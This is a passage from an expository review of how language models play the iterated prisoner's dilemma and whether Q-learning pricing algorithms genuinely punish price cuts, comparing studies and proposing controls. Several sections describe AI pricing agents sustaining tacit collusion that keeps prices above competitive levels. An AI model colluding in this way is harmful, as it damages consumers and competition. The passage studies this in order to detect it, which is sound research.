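The names in the last column are convenient but approximate. Gemini cooperated after mutual defection 42% of the time, which is slightly closer to grim trigger's 0% than to win-stay, lose-shift's 100%. Pal and colleagues called the rule roughly grim trigger when they found the same rate in a later experiment. Llama forgave about twice as often after mutual defection as after its partner exploited it, whereas generous tit-for-tat would forgive equally often in both cases.

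With only fifty answers, the measured rates are also somewhat imprecise. Pal and colleagues report Wilson intervals, a standard way to account for chance in small samples. A count of 0 in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%, and Gemini's 21 in 50 is compatible with a rate between 29% and 56%.

### What one accidental defection does to a pair

These numbers are enough to work out what happens when two copies of the same model have been cooperating and one of them defects by accident. After that round there is a victim, who cooperated, and an offender, who defected. Let a be the chance that the victim cooperates next, b the chance that the offender does, and d the chance that each player cooperates after mutual defection. Let x be the average number of rounds the pair needs to get back to mutual cooperation from a round in which only one of them cooperated, and y the average number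 from a round of mutual defection. Every round played adds one to the count and takes the pair to its next situation, so

x = 1 + [a(1−b) + b(1−a)]x + (1−a)(1−b)y

y = 1 + 2d(1−d)x + (1−d)²y.

Mutual cooperation needs no term because the count stops once it occurs. Mutual cooperation also lasts, since all five models cooperated 50 times out of 50 after it.

For Gemini, a = 0, b = 0.02 and d = 0.42, so the equations become x = 1 + 0.02x + 0.98y and y = 1 + 0.487x + 0.336y. The solution is x ≈ 9.5 and y ≈ 8.5, so two Geminis need about nine and a half rounds on average to recover from one slip. Recovery is slow because the victim always retaliates, the offender nearly always keeps defecting, and the pair can get out of mutual defection only if both cooperate in the same round, which has a probability of 0.42², or about 18%. Given the uncertainty in the 42%, the true average could be anywhere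 from about 6 to 18 rounds.

For Llama, a = 0.26, b = 0.98 and d = 0.56, which gives x ≈ 3.9. For GPT-5, a = 0, b = 0.54 and d = 1, which gives x ≈ 3.2. For Claude, the first equation becomes x = 1 + x, which has no solution because two Forgivers alternate forever. Two copies of GPT-4o, which play grim trigger, also never recover.

The number of points a pair loses after a slip depends on how the agents play before they recover, as well as on how long recovery takes. Compared with mutual cooperation, each player loses an average of half a point in a round where one exploits the other, and 2 points in a round of mutual defection. Counting the slip itself, two Llamas lose about 2.1 points each before they recover, while two copies of GPT-5 lose about 3.1, even though they recover slightly sooner. The Llamas spend nearly all of that time taking turns exploiting each other, whereas the GPT-5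 pair always goes through a round of mutual defection. Two Geminis lose about 13 points each. Two Claudes alternate endlessly and lose half a point each per round, so they would take about 26 rounds to lose as much as the Geminis do before recovering. Two copies of GPT-4o lose 2 points each per round for as long as the game lasts.

All this is calculated from single answers, not observed play. Pal and colleagues also entered the five rules in tournaments, computing the payoffs for games with a 1% chance of stopping after each round. Claude's rule won 12 of the 15 tournaments in which each rule also met its own copy. But these calculations included no accidental defections, and the winning margins could be tiny. In the first experiment, GPT-5 beat Claude by 14.9793 points to 14.9792. The only trouble in that tournament came from Gemini, which opened with a defection 18% of the time. Claude's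 rule averaged 2.98 points a round against Gemini, and GPT-4o's grim rule averaged 2.85. Gemini averaged 3.00 against Claude but only 2.59 against GPT-4o. The grudge therefore reduced Gemini's score more than GPT-4o's, though it reduced both.

### Two rounds of history instead of one

If a model followed a memory-one rule, showing it an extra round of history would not change its choices. Pal and colleagues repeated the questions with the last two rounds in the prompt. This gave 21 situations (the opening, four possible second rounds and sixteen later ones), and they again collected 50 answers to each. Most of the rules changed, and the same kind of calculation shows how much the changes affect recovery.

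| Model | Rounds to recover, one round shown | Rounds to recover, two rounds shown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | Never |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never (alternates) | Never |
| GPT-4o | Never | Never |

With two rounds in view, Gemini no longer returned to cooperation after a slip. It cooperated after mutual defection 29 times in 50 if the round before that had been mutual cooperation, and 0 times in 50 otherwise. After a slip, mutual defection always follows a round in which only one player defected, so the situation in which Gemini sometimes cooperates again never comes up.

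Claude also did worse with two rounds in view than with one. After defecting against a cooperating partner, it cooperated again immediately 50 times out of 50 when it could see one round. When it could see two, and both players had cooperated before the defection, it kept defecting 50 times out of 50. It also retaliated for an extra round when its partner had defected against it. Two copies settle into a four-round cycle in which both defect every other round and take turns exploiting each other in between. They average 1.75 points per round, compared with 2.5 under the one-round version of Claude's rule.

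Llama moved the other way. It now cooperated 38 times in 50 directly after a first exploitation and refused only when its partner had exploited it twice in a row. An opponent can take advantage of this two-round rule, so it isn't a partner strategy. The two-round rules of Claude and GPT-4o are partner strategies, even though neither can restore cooperation after a single mistake, because the definition assumes that no player makes mistakes.

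### Changing the length of the game and the payoffs

The remaining experiments went back to one round of history and changed one other thing at a time. The first varied the stated probability that the interaction ends after each round (1%, 10%, 20% or 50%). Claude's answers stayed the same, while Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the expected game got shorter.

Without the sentence giving a stopping probability, Llama forgave 13 of 50 exploitations. With it, Llama played grim trigger whether the probability was 1% or 50%. The only exceptions were 2 cooperative answers in 50 after mutual defection at 10%. A stopping probability of 1% means a hundred rounds on average, which gives a player good reason to restore cooperation. Llama seems to have reacted to the presence of a probability and ignored its value.

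Yet Llama is the only model whose rule was a Nash equilibrium at all four values. Grim trigger deters whenever δ is at least 0.5, and the tested values ran from 0.5 to 0.99, so a model can pass this test by playing grim trigger every time, without using δ. Rules that fail the test can miss equilibrium by very different amounts. To measure this, Pal and colleagues drew a million random memory-one opponents and counted how many earned more against the rule than the rule earns against a copy of itself. For Claude, the share rose from 2% at the lowest stopping probability to 100% at the highest. Gemini's adjustments missed equilibrium only slightly, as the share stayed below 0.1% up to a stopping probability of 20% and reached about 5% at 50%.

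The supplement's two tables of results for this experiment give different rates for GPT-4o and Gemini, so the exact rates for these two models are not reliable. Across the four stopping probabilities, GPT-4o cooperated after mutual defection 34%, 34%, 60% and 26% of the time in the raw counts, but 82%, 26%, 54% and 56% of the time in the table of estimated rules. Neither sequence looks like the product of a calculation, so that judgement of GPT-4o still holds. The judgement of Gemini also holds, because its cooperation in the opening round falls steadily in both tables.

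Pal and colleagues next varied the payoffs by raising a parameter g from 0 to 10. Each player got 10 points for mutual cooperation and g for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 10 + g and the cooperator got 0. Defecting therefore gained a player g points whatever the partner did. Against Forgiver, a player who defects every time gets 10 + g and g in turn, an average of 5 + g, which beats the 10 points from steady cooperation when g is above 5. Claude played Forgiver up to g = 9, where a constant defector would average 14 points a round against it.

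GPT-4o responded to the payoffs, playing win-stay, lose-shift when g was 0 or 1 and something very close to grim trigger when g was 2 or more. It was right to become less forgiving as g rose, but it did so earlier than it needed to, because in a long game a one-round punishment still deters defection at g = 4. GPT-5's cooperation after mutual defection drifted down from 50 in 50 at g = 0 to 24 in 50 at g = 9. Llama's forgiveness after exploitation varied with no visible pattern. It reached 47 in 50 at g = 10, where forgiving achieves nothing because mutual cooperation no longer yields a higher payoff than mutual defection.

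In a control experiment, the models were told that there would be no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each defected 50 times out of 50. So Claude's choices do depend on whether there will be further interaction, even though they didn't vary with how long it would last. Gemini cooperated 8 times in 50. Llama cooperated all 50 times, so the prospect of later rounds can't be what makes it cooperate.

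### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues also tried nine framings, each a single sentence inserted into the original prompt. The table gives the closest standard rule for some of them.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maximize your own number of points." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
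| "Play like a pro." | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | Forgiver | Always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Forgiver |

As expected, all five models defected when told to exploit their partner. The instruction to maximise points is more revealing because it adds almost nothing to the prompt, which already described the final reward as the total number of points. In a long repeated game, a player collects the most points by sustaining cooperation, yet three of the five models switched to defecting always or nearly always. In the tournament between the resulting rules, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o each scored about 6.8, less than half of what each had scored without the instruction. Llama, which kept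 cooperating until provoked, won with about 9.0.

GPT-4o's grudge was easy to remove. With a sentence in the prompt asking it to think about fair outcomes, it cooperated in all 50 trials after exploiting its partner and in all 50 after mutual defection. It still retaliated in 47 of 50 trials immediately after being exploited. At that rate, two copies would take turns exploiting each other for about 17 rounds on average before recovering. With a sentence asking it to keep the other's welfare in mind instead, it forgave 26 of 50 exploitations, which reduces the calculated recovery time to about two rounds.

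Claude's behaviour is closest to a fixed rule when only the numbers in the prompt vary, since neither the stopping probability nor any payoff that left the game a dilemma changed its answers. But its answers did change when the prompt added a round of history or told it to think about winning or to be a saint, so the rule is not a disposition in the strict sense. Claude and Llama may instead have several ready-made responses, with the wording of the prompt determining which one they give. GPT-5 looks most like a model that calculates. It adjusted gradually to both the stopping probability and the payoffs, and it was the only model to defect in the final round when the prompt announced the number of rounds.

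### Strategic fingerprints from tournament play

The other way to reconstruct a rule is to record many games and count the agent's choices. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, did this for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. In most of their seven tournaments, two copies each of two language models played against two copies each of ten classic strategies. Every player met every other, and over five phases the strategies that scored well gained copies while those that scored poorly died out. The prompt gave the payoffs, the probability of stopping (10%, 25% or 75%) and up to 20 past moves, and the models had to write a reason followed by C or D. They made 31,949 decisions in total.

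Payne and Alloui-Cros computed how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. They call these four rates the model's strategic fingerprint. The rates below all come from tournaments with a 10% stopping probability. The "mixed field" is the tournament with the ten classic strategies. In the "showdown", the three models played each other, a random player and a program that infers its opponent's strategy by Bayesian updating.

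| Model | Field | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Mixed field | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | Showdown | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mixed field | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Showdown | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Showdown | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

These look like memory-one rules, but Pal and colleagues object that they aren't, because the models could see up to 20 moves and may have responded to any of them. An agent that uses a longer history can follow one rule and still show different cooperation rates against different partners. Suppose an agent forgives a partner's first defection and defects forever after the second. Against a partner who defects only once, it cooperates after the one time it is exploited, a rate of 1. Against a constant defector, it cooperates after the first exploitation but not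 the second, a rate of one half.

Something like this may have happened to GPT-4o mini. Its rate of forgiveness after exploitation rose from 16% to 47% between two tournaments with the same stopping probability and the same form of prompt. Perhaps the model forgave a defection more readily after a long friendly record than when it came from a habitual defector, or perhaps it met the random player more often. The pooled rate can't separate these possibilities.

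Some of the rates are also based on very few cases. In the tournament with a 75% stopping probability, GPT-4o mini's rate of forgiveness after exploitation is 0.167. Payne and Alloui-Cros mention five retaliations in that tournament, so the rate must mean one forgiving move out of six. They describe the model in that tournament as an unconditional cooperator, but it nearly always retaliated on the few occasions when a partner exploited it and the match continued.

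The two methods' results differ most for Claude. Claude 3 Haiku kept cooperating after 63% of exploitations, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so after none of 50. GPT-4o mini forgave some exploitations, and GPT-4o forgave none. The Gemini results are roughly similar after exploitation, but Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated far more often than 2.5 Flash after mutual defection (42% against 8% to 15%). The two studies share no model, so we can't attribute all of these differences to method. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* notes that the tournament models were small and in some cases old, and that the patterns might not hold for stronger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4. Pal and colleagues later tested models of both kinds, but they also changed the labels, the visible history and the form of the answer.

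### What the models' stated reasons add

Fingerprints have one advantage over bare letters because Payne and Alloui-Cros collected a reason with every move. They drew a random 10% of the reasons, about 3,200, and had two language models, Claude 3 Haiku and a version of Gemini Flash, code each one for whether it mentioned the time horizon and whether it modelled the opponent. The coders agreed on 84% of the horizon labels and 87% of the opponent labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75 for the horizon labels and 0.60 for the opponent labels. Most of the disagreement about opponents arose because Gemini required an explicit guess about the opponent's type, while Claude accepted any reason that referred to the opponent's past moves.

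Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasons drive the choices. Their best evidence on retaliation is that when a partner had just defected, GPT-4o mini retaliated 76% of the time if it modelled the opponent in its written reason and never if it didn't. However, there were only about 23 cases where it did not model the opponent, and the link is partly true by definition, because "They defected, so I will defect" counts as modelling on the looser standard and is also what a retaliating model would write.

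The models' mistakes are more persuasive evidence that the written reason shapes the move. In a tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini once calculated that the match would last four rounds on average instead of 1.33, and cooperated for the sake of those later rounds. It almost never cooperated otherwise in that tournament. GPT-4o mini once wrote that both sides had cooperated throughout, although its partner had just defected, and it cooperated again. In both cases the move fitted the false statement rather than the facts. However, a model already inclined to cooperate might also produce a false reason for doing so, and two examples can't rule that out.

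Pal and colleagues asked for only a single letter, so they did not collect this kind of evidence, and the format may also have affected the answers. GPT-5, which ran at high reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons by default, could both do hidden reasoning before answering. The other three models had to answer immediately. GPT-5 and Gemini were also the only two that responded sensibly to the stopping probability, so Claude's indifference to it may be limited to answers it gives without reasoning first.

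The prompt's layout raises another doubt, mainly about Llama. L was always the cooperative move and always listed first, so some of Llama's generosity could come from a bias towards the first option. Akata and colleagues dropped several small models because of this bias. Llama chose L in several situations where cooperating made no sense, including all 50 one-shot games. It can't prefer the first option in every situation, though, because it chose R readily enough once the prompt stated a stopping probability.

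## Checking that apparent punishment is real: the case of pricing algorithms

A reconstructed rule shows when an agent defects, but not whether the defections work as punishment. The Q-learner that Usui and Ueda trained against grim trigger learned grim trigger's rule only because it had too little experience of defecting. Economists have studied this problem closely in pricing algorithms, partly because it matters for competition law. Two sellers who keep prices high by punishing each other's price cuts behave like a cartel, even if they never communicate. But if prices stay high only because neither seller has learned that undercutting pays, a regulator would find no threat between them.

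### The pricing game and the forced price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers of similar products who set prices over and over again. In each period both choose at the same time from 15 evenly spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97, and each unit costs 1 to make. At prices p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

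q₁ = e^((2−p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2−p₁)/0.25) + e^((2−p₂)/0.25) + 1)

and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. If each seller chooses the best price given the other's, both charge about 1.47, the competitive price. If they maximised their joint profit, both would charge 1.925, the monopoly price.

The pricing game is a prisoner's dilemma with extra moves, in which a high price is cooperation and undercutting is defection. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reduces the list of prices to the competitive and monopoly prices, which gives payoffs of T = 0.368, R = 0.338, P = 0.223 and S = 0.118. With those payoffs, grim trigger deters defection when the discount factor δ is at least 0.21, and win-stay, lose-shift, which punishes for one period, deters it when δ is at least 0.27. Calvano and colleagues set δ at 0.95, so a single period of real punishment would be more than enough to deter undercutting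 in the two-price game.

Each seller is a Q-learner that sees only the two prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are 15 × 15 = 225 states, and each seller's table holds a value for every price in every state, or 3,375 values. The sellers start by pricing at random and experiment less over time. A session ends when neither seller's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods, and sessions last at least several hundred thousand periods. In 1,000 sessions at the main setting, the sellers captured on average 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made.

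High profits alone don't show that sellers punish each other. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until prices had settled, then forced one seller to undercut the other for one period, at the price that would earn it the most in that period. Then they let both sellers follow their learned tables again. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices climbed back to their earlier levels, usually within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 however large the forced cut had been. The lost profit in those periods made the undercut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

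Calvano and colleagues read this as punishment followed by forgiveness. They never found grim trigger, in which a seller never forgives an undercut. They suggest this is because sellers who are still experimenting will sooner or later undercut by chance, which would leave an unforgiving pair stuck at low prices. They also tested conditions in which punishment can't work. The profit gain fell to 16% when sellers were short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.35, and sellers with no memory of past prices did only slightly better than competitive ones.

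### Repeating the test on frozen agents

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt this market and trained 1,024 pairs of sellers. They then tested the trained policies with learning switched off. The pairs averaged 0.67 on a collusion index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

The original finding held up. After a forced undercut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier prices or price cycle. So both sides of the dispute agree on what the sellers do after an undercut but disagree about the cause.

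For comparison, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) used an agent that definitely punishes, a frozen Q-learner from a much simpler market. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 5, and the cheaper seller serves all 60 customers, who will pay at most 4. The learner plays win-stay, lose-shift, charging 4 if both sellers charged 4 in the previous period or both charged 1, and charging 1 otherwise. A partner who undercuts from 4 to 3 earns 180 instead of 120, then 30 instead of 120 in the punishment period, when both charge 1. Undercutting therefore doesn't pay if 120 + 120δ ≥ 180 + 30δ, or δ ≥ 2/3, where δ is the weight on next-period profit. The game continued with probability 0.95, which is above that threshold. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also reports that the most successful Q-learners in a simple market learn win-stay, lose-shift.

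### Forcing the price up

If a seller cuts its price because its partner cheated, it shouldn't do so when the partner raises its price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by forcing one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period. By the demand formula above, a seller charging 1.78 earns about 22% more in a period when its partner goes from 1.78 to 1.925. Yet in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other seller responded by cutting its own price below its earlier level, to about 1.51 on average. Prices then recovered just as they did after an undercut.

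Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found that price rises as well as price cuts set off price wars. They add that algorithms may settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and then penalise departures from those too.

The forced rise rules out the simplest reading of the original test, that the seller responds specifically to being cheated, because here the partner had done the opposite. But it doesn't rule out punishment altogether. A seller might enforce one pair of prices by punishing every departure from it, as the learner in Normann and colleagues' experiment does. If its partner raised its price from 4 to 5, it would charge 1 in the next period. Epivent and Lambin accept that such a rule can be part of an equilibrium, as do Lopes de Moraes and De Losso.

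### Tracing the return from every state

The next control concerns forgiveness. Once both tables are frozen, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so play must eventually settle on fixed prices or a repeating cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso traced play from all 225 price pairs. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of algorithms (89%), play settled on the same prices or cycle from every starting point.

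Such a pair will return to its usual prices after an undercut, a price rise or any other disturbance, so its return after an undercut isn't evidence of forgiveness. Calvano and colleagues had found the same property in 92% of their sessions but took it as a sign that the sellers were good at restarting cooperation.

To measure how often a pair of sellers would return if it had learned nothing, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the forced-undercut test on 1,024 pairs with random tables.

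| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that returned to the earlier prices | 99% | 70% |
| Average periods to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns to an index above 0.3 | 94% | 68% |

Training made the return faster, more reliable and more likely to lead back to high prices. But prices can return 70% of the time without any learning, so a tester could conclude very little from seeing them return in most trials.

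The single destination seems less decisive than Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest when they call it their pivotal test, because an algorithm that really punishes can have one too. For example, two copies of Normann and colleagues' learner reach the price of 4 within two periods from any of the 36 possible price pairs. The test shows that the return is weak evidence of forgiveness, but not whether the low prices before the return deter anyone.

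A table with 225 states is large enough to hold a punishment rule, so the sellers could have learned one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked this by writing two such rules into the table by hand. The first charged the competitive price while its partner undercut, and forgave once the undercutting stopped. The second was grim trigger, which kept punishing if its own price in the previous period had been low. Against a partner who undercut for five periods and then stopped, the first rule punished for exactly five periods and the second never stopped punishing.

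### Changing the partner

An agent that has learned a rule should still follow it with a new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each of their 2,048 frozen sellers with a scripted grim-trigger partner. They started the game at the cooperative price because, from a random start, the partner would have treated the first price as a defection and punished it immediately. Within four periods, 1,577 of the sellers (77%) had undercut the partner, which ended cooperation permanently.

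This rules out the idea that the sellers had learned a general lesson that undercutting brings punishment. It is weaker evidence about whether they can recognise a punisher. Until someone undercuts, a grim partner charges the same price as one who always cooperates, so a frozen seller cannot tell them apart. The test also doesn't show how the sellers respond to an undercut, because the grim partner never undercuts first. It does show that most of them won't hold a cooperative price with a stranger. The average index against nine scripted partners was only 0.155, and it was no higher than 0.22 even against a partner that always charged the monopoly price.

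The researchers also paired sellers from different training runs. Across 2,000 random re-matchings, the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn had run this test in 2022 with 20 prices instead of 15, and found that re-matched sellers went back to competitive prices on average. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning that each seller had adapted too closely to its training partner.

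Calvano and colleagues had also re-matched sellers, but with learning switched on. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again in less than a tenth of the original training time as the sellers adapted to each other. With learning on, it is hard to separate what the sellers had learned before re-matching from what they learned afterwards, so the later tests switched learning off.

Two real punishers could also fail this test if they had settled on different prices, since each would treat the other's usual price as an offence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore looked separately at re-matched sellers whose original pairs had converged to the same price. The index for these sellers was just as low, at 0.138. It averages over all 225 starting states. Two sellers who already agreed on a price could hold it if they started there, but they had no shared way to return to it from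 any other state. The "forgiveness" in the original test therefore depended on the two sellers having learned together, and neither had a forgiving rule that it could use with a new partner.

### Whether undercutting pays

None of these controls directly tests deterrence, the most important criterion for calling something a punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated Calvano and colleagues' profit calculation. Undercutting for one period was unprofitable in 946 of 1,024 pairs (92%). On average, the algorithm that undercut gained 0.035 in profit in that period and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards.

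But in this test the cheater goes straight back to its own learned table, under which it charges a low price too, so it causes some of its own loss. Calvano and colleagues remark that the cheater almost seems to take part in its own punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that algorithms can learn reward-punishment schemes that don't depend on the rival's actions at all, so that only "self-punishment" keeps prices high.

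A better test lets the cheater choose its later prices freely. Suppose the partner's frozen table prescribes the price f(s) in state s. The most that the cheater can earn from that state onwards is

V(s) = max over p of [π(p, f(s)) + δV(p, f(s))],

where π is the profit for the current period and the two prices (p, f(s)) become the next state. Because the partner no longer learns, this is an ordinary planning problem with 225 states, and a computer can solve it exactly.

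Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed every seller's best response to its rival. On average, it earned 17.5% more than the policy the seller had learned, and in the most extreme case 93.7% more. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best response, and only one pair had both sellers doing so. The price war therefore deters a seller that undercuts once and then returns to its learned policy, but a seller that plans ahead can usually profit from undercutting. Normann and colleagues' learner passes this test, since even the best deviation gains nothing against it.

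den Boer and colleagues had argued earlier that strategies which aren't collusive can produce the same drop and recovery in prices, so the pattern proves little by itself. With two prices there are only 16 strategies for each seller and 256 pairs, and they checked them all. With 15 prices the number of pairs has 530 digits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso got around this by fixing one seller's table and solving for the other's best reply, which requires no list of strategies.

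Their result is hard to reconcile with the original paper. Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions reached a Nash equilibrium, that sellers gave up only 0.2% of their profit on average by not playing a best response, and that even a smart opponent could exploit them very little. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suspect that the 0.2% measures only the gain from changing one price and then returning to the learned policy. Calvano and colleagues describe their calculation ambiguously. They refer to best responses, but they also say that they found the true values by solving a system of linear equations. This is consistent with keeping the later policy fixed, because the equation for the best policy contains a maximum and so isn't linear.

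Differences in training may account for part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their main group for a fixed two million periods and restarted play every 10,000 periods from a random state. When they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best deviation still gained 10.4%. That supports their conclusion, but five pairs are too few to estimate the typical gain under that rule.

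### Why prices fall if nobody is punishing

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the pattern to gaps in the sellers' training. As experimentation fades, a pair visits only a few states around its usual prices, and the rest of each seller's table stays nearly untrained. High prices last because neither seller tries the deviations that would raise its profit. If they are right, a longer price list should weaken coordination, because the same amount of experimentation has to cover more states. When they increased the number of prices from 15 to 200, the index fell from 0.64 to 0.23.

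What sellers learn early in training may also help explain why they respond to a disturbance with low prices. den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best reply to a rival who picks prices at random is 1.58, whatever the prices were in the previous period. Every seller faces such a rival at the start of training, and Calvano and colleagues set the initial table values on that assumption. In states it rarely visits later, a seller would still choose a price close to 1.58. A seller used to charging 1.78 would then cut its price in almost any unfamiliar state, even if it wasn't punishing its rival. This can't fully explain the cuts, because prices after a forced undercut usually fall further, to between about 1.47 and 1.54.

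### The case for real punishment

Calvano and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism. They point out that after a small forced undercut, both sellers lower their prices further before raising them again. A system that returned mechanically to its resting point, like a ball in a bowl, wouldn't move further away first. This argument holds for a smooth system, but the entries in a Q-table needn't vary smoothly from one state to the next. If the table leads to a low price in most unfamiliar states, a small disturbance can easily cause a large drop.

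Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues' evidence on patience is harder to dismiss. Profits fell steeply as they made the sellers more short-sighted, as we would expect if the threat of future losses holds prices up. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran all their tests at a discount factor of 0.95, so they have no rival explanation for this. A later paper by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, *Algorithmic Collusion*, reaffirms that algorithms which explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say this judgement rests on the response to a forced undercut and on the role of patience, and their own tests undermine only the first.

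Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, comes closer to confirming the original reading. Frick's sellers are soft actor-critic agents, which use one neural network to choose prices and another to estimate how good those choices are. They can choose any price in the range instead of one from a list of 15, and an update for one pair of prices also affects their response to nearby prices. Frick trained 100 pairs of sellers for 50,000 periods, stopped their learning, and then forced one seller in each pair to undercut the other for one period. In every run that Frick retained, the rival punished the undercut for one period and then prices gradually recovered.

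Frick retained only the cases in which the undercut was unprofitable, which were 36% of the deviations tested. This selection almost guarantees some costly response in every retained case, but it doesn't guarantee the consistent shape of those responses. Profits were also modest. The average gain was about 30% of the way from competitive to monopoly profit, less than the 40% benchmark for sellers who price at random.

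Some of Frick's other results suggest real punishment. Of the undercuts that were unprofitable when they lasted one period, 83% were still unprofitable when the cheater repeated them for five. In the one run Frick maps in detail, prices recover after a small departure but end up close to the competitive level after a large one. The response in that run depends on the size of the offence, unlike the response of a pair that returns to the same prices from every state.

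Frick's findings don't contradict those of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who limit their claims to Q-learners with tables. On the one test that both studies ran, the Q-learners did better, because a one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, compared with 36% of Frick's deviations. Frick did not calculate the best deviation and leaves re-matching to future work, so nobody can yet say whether Frick's agents would pass those two tests, which the Q-learners failed.

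There are also theoretical reasons to expect both real and merely apparent punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that Q-learners can lock in high prices with positive probability because they never try undercutting and so never learn that it is profitable. The same mechanism can lock in the competitive price. But the paper also describes learned tables that amount to grim trigger, which is a real punishment and an equilibrium when the sellers are patient enough. A tester therefore has to check the particular agent, because knowing that it is a Q-learner isn't enough to tell whether it punishes.

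Even real punishment may not stop a partner from cheating. When Normann and colleagues let people choose whether to have the win-stay, lose-shift learner set their prices, some participants undercut the algorithm anyway. By the last game, prices were lower than in a group that had no algorithm.

### A checklist for other agents

A tester can use the same controls on any agent whose learning they can switch off. The last column shows how a real punisher that plays win-stay, lose-shift would respond.

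| Control | What the tester does | What the real punisher does |
|---|---|---|
| Generous shock | Forces the partner to make an unusually generous move | Punishes it |
| Every starting state | Traces play from every possible previous round | Always returns to cooperation |
| Random rules | Runs the same test on agents with random rules | Returns more reliably than they do |
| Scripted punisher | Pairs the agent with grim trigger, starting from cooperation | Keeps cooperating |
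| Re-matching | Pairs frozen agents from separate training runs | Cooperates if the other agent has learned the same rule |
| Best deviation | Calculates the most profitable reply to the agent's frozen rule | Leaves the partner nothing to gain if δ is high enough |

The first two controls can't distinguish this punisher from the Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested, because the punisher and the Q-learners give the same results. The most informative control is the best deviation, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic to compute for a memory-one rule in the prisoner's dilemma.

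Researchers have already applied some of these controls to language models. Pal and colleagues asked models for a move after every possible previous round, which provides the data needed to trace play from every state. They also checked whether each model's rule was a Nash equilibrium, which included testing for the best deviation. Claude Sonnet 4's rule failed that check even though it always retaliated. Like the price wars, its retaliation looked like punishment but did not fully deter deviations.

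The random-rule comparison is easy to work out for the prisoner's dilemma. Of the eight deterministic memory-one rules that cooperate at the start and after mutual cooperation, three return to mutual cooperation after one copy accidentally defects against another. A model that recovers from a slip in self-play therefore does what three in eight random rules would also do.

The evidence from the other controls is weaker. A generous shock requires a game with more than two moves, because no move in the prisoner's dilemma is more generous than cooperating. In Yao and colleagues' production game, a Gemini agent did not retaliate when its partner cut output below the cooperative level, but this was a single run and the partner had just betrayed the agent. Jung and colleagues' generous partner resembles a scripted punisher, though it forgives too often to count as grim trigger.

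Re-matching matters most for language models that have trained together. The models in Pal and colleagues' ten-round games came from different companies and still cooperated until the last round, so their cooperation didn't depend on a convention learned with one partner. Normann and colleagues cite simulations in which language models set prices collusively. The full set of controls, including the forced price rise, would apply to those simulations.

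## How retaliation arises when agents learn together

The pricing algorithms were rewarded only for their profits, and most agents that learn the repeated prisoner's dilemma by playing it are rewarded only for the points they score. Neither receives a separate reward for retaliating against a price cut or a defection. Defection earns more than cooperation in any single round, which is enough to explain why an agent defects after a defection. It is harder to explain why a learner would cooperate at other times, and why it would return to cooperation after retaliating.

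### Why two learners often end up defecting

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) studied this game when most reinforcement learning research involved a single agent or agents with shared interests. They chose Q-learning because it needs no model of the game and can learn during play, which suits a game against an unknown opponent. The learner chose its moves based on the players' previous moves, so it could in principle learn to retaliate.

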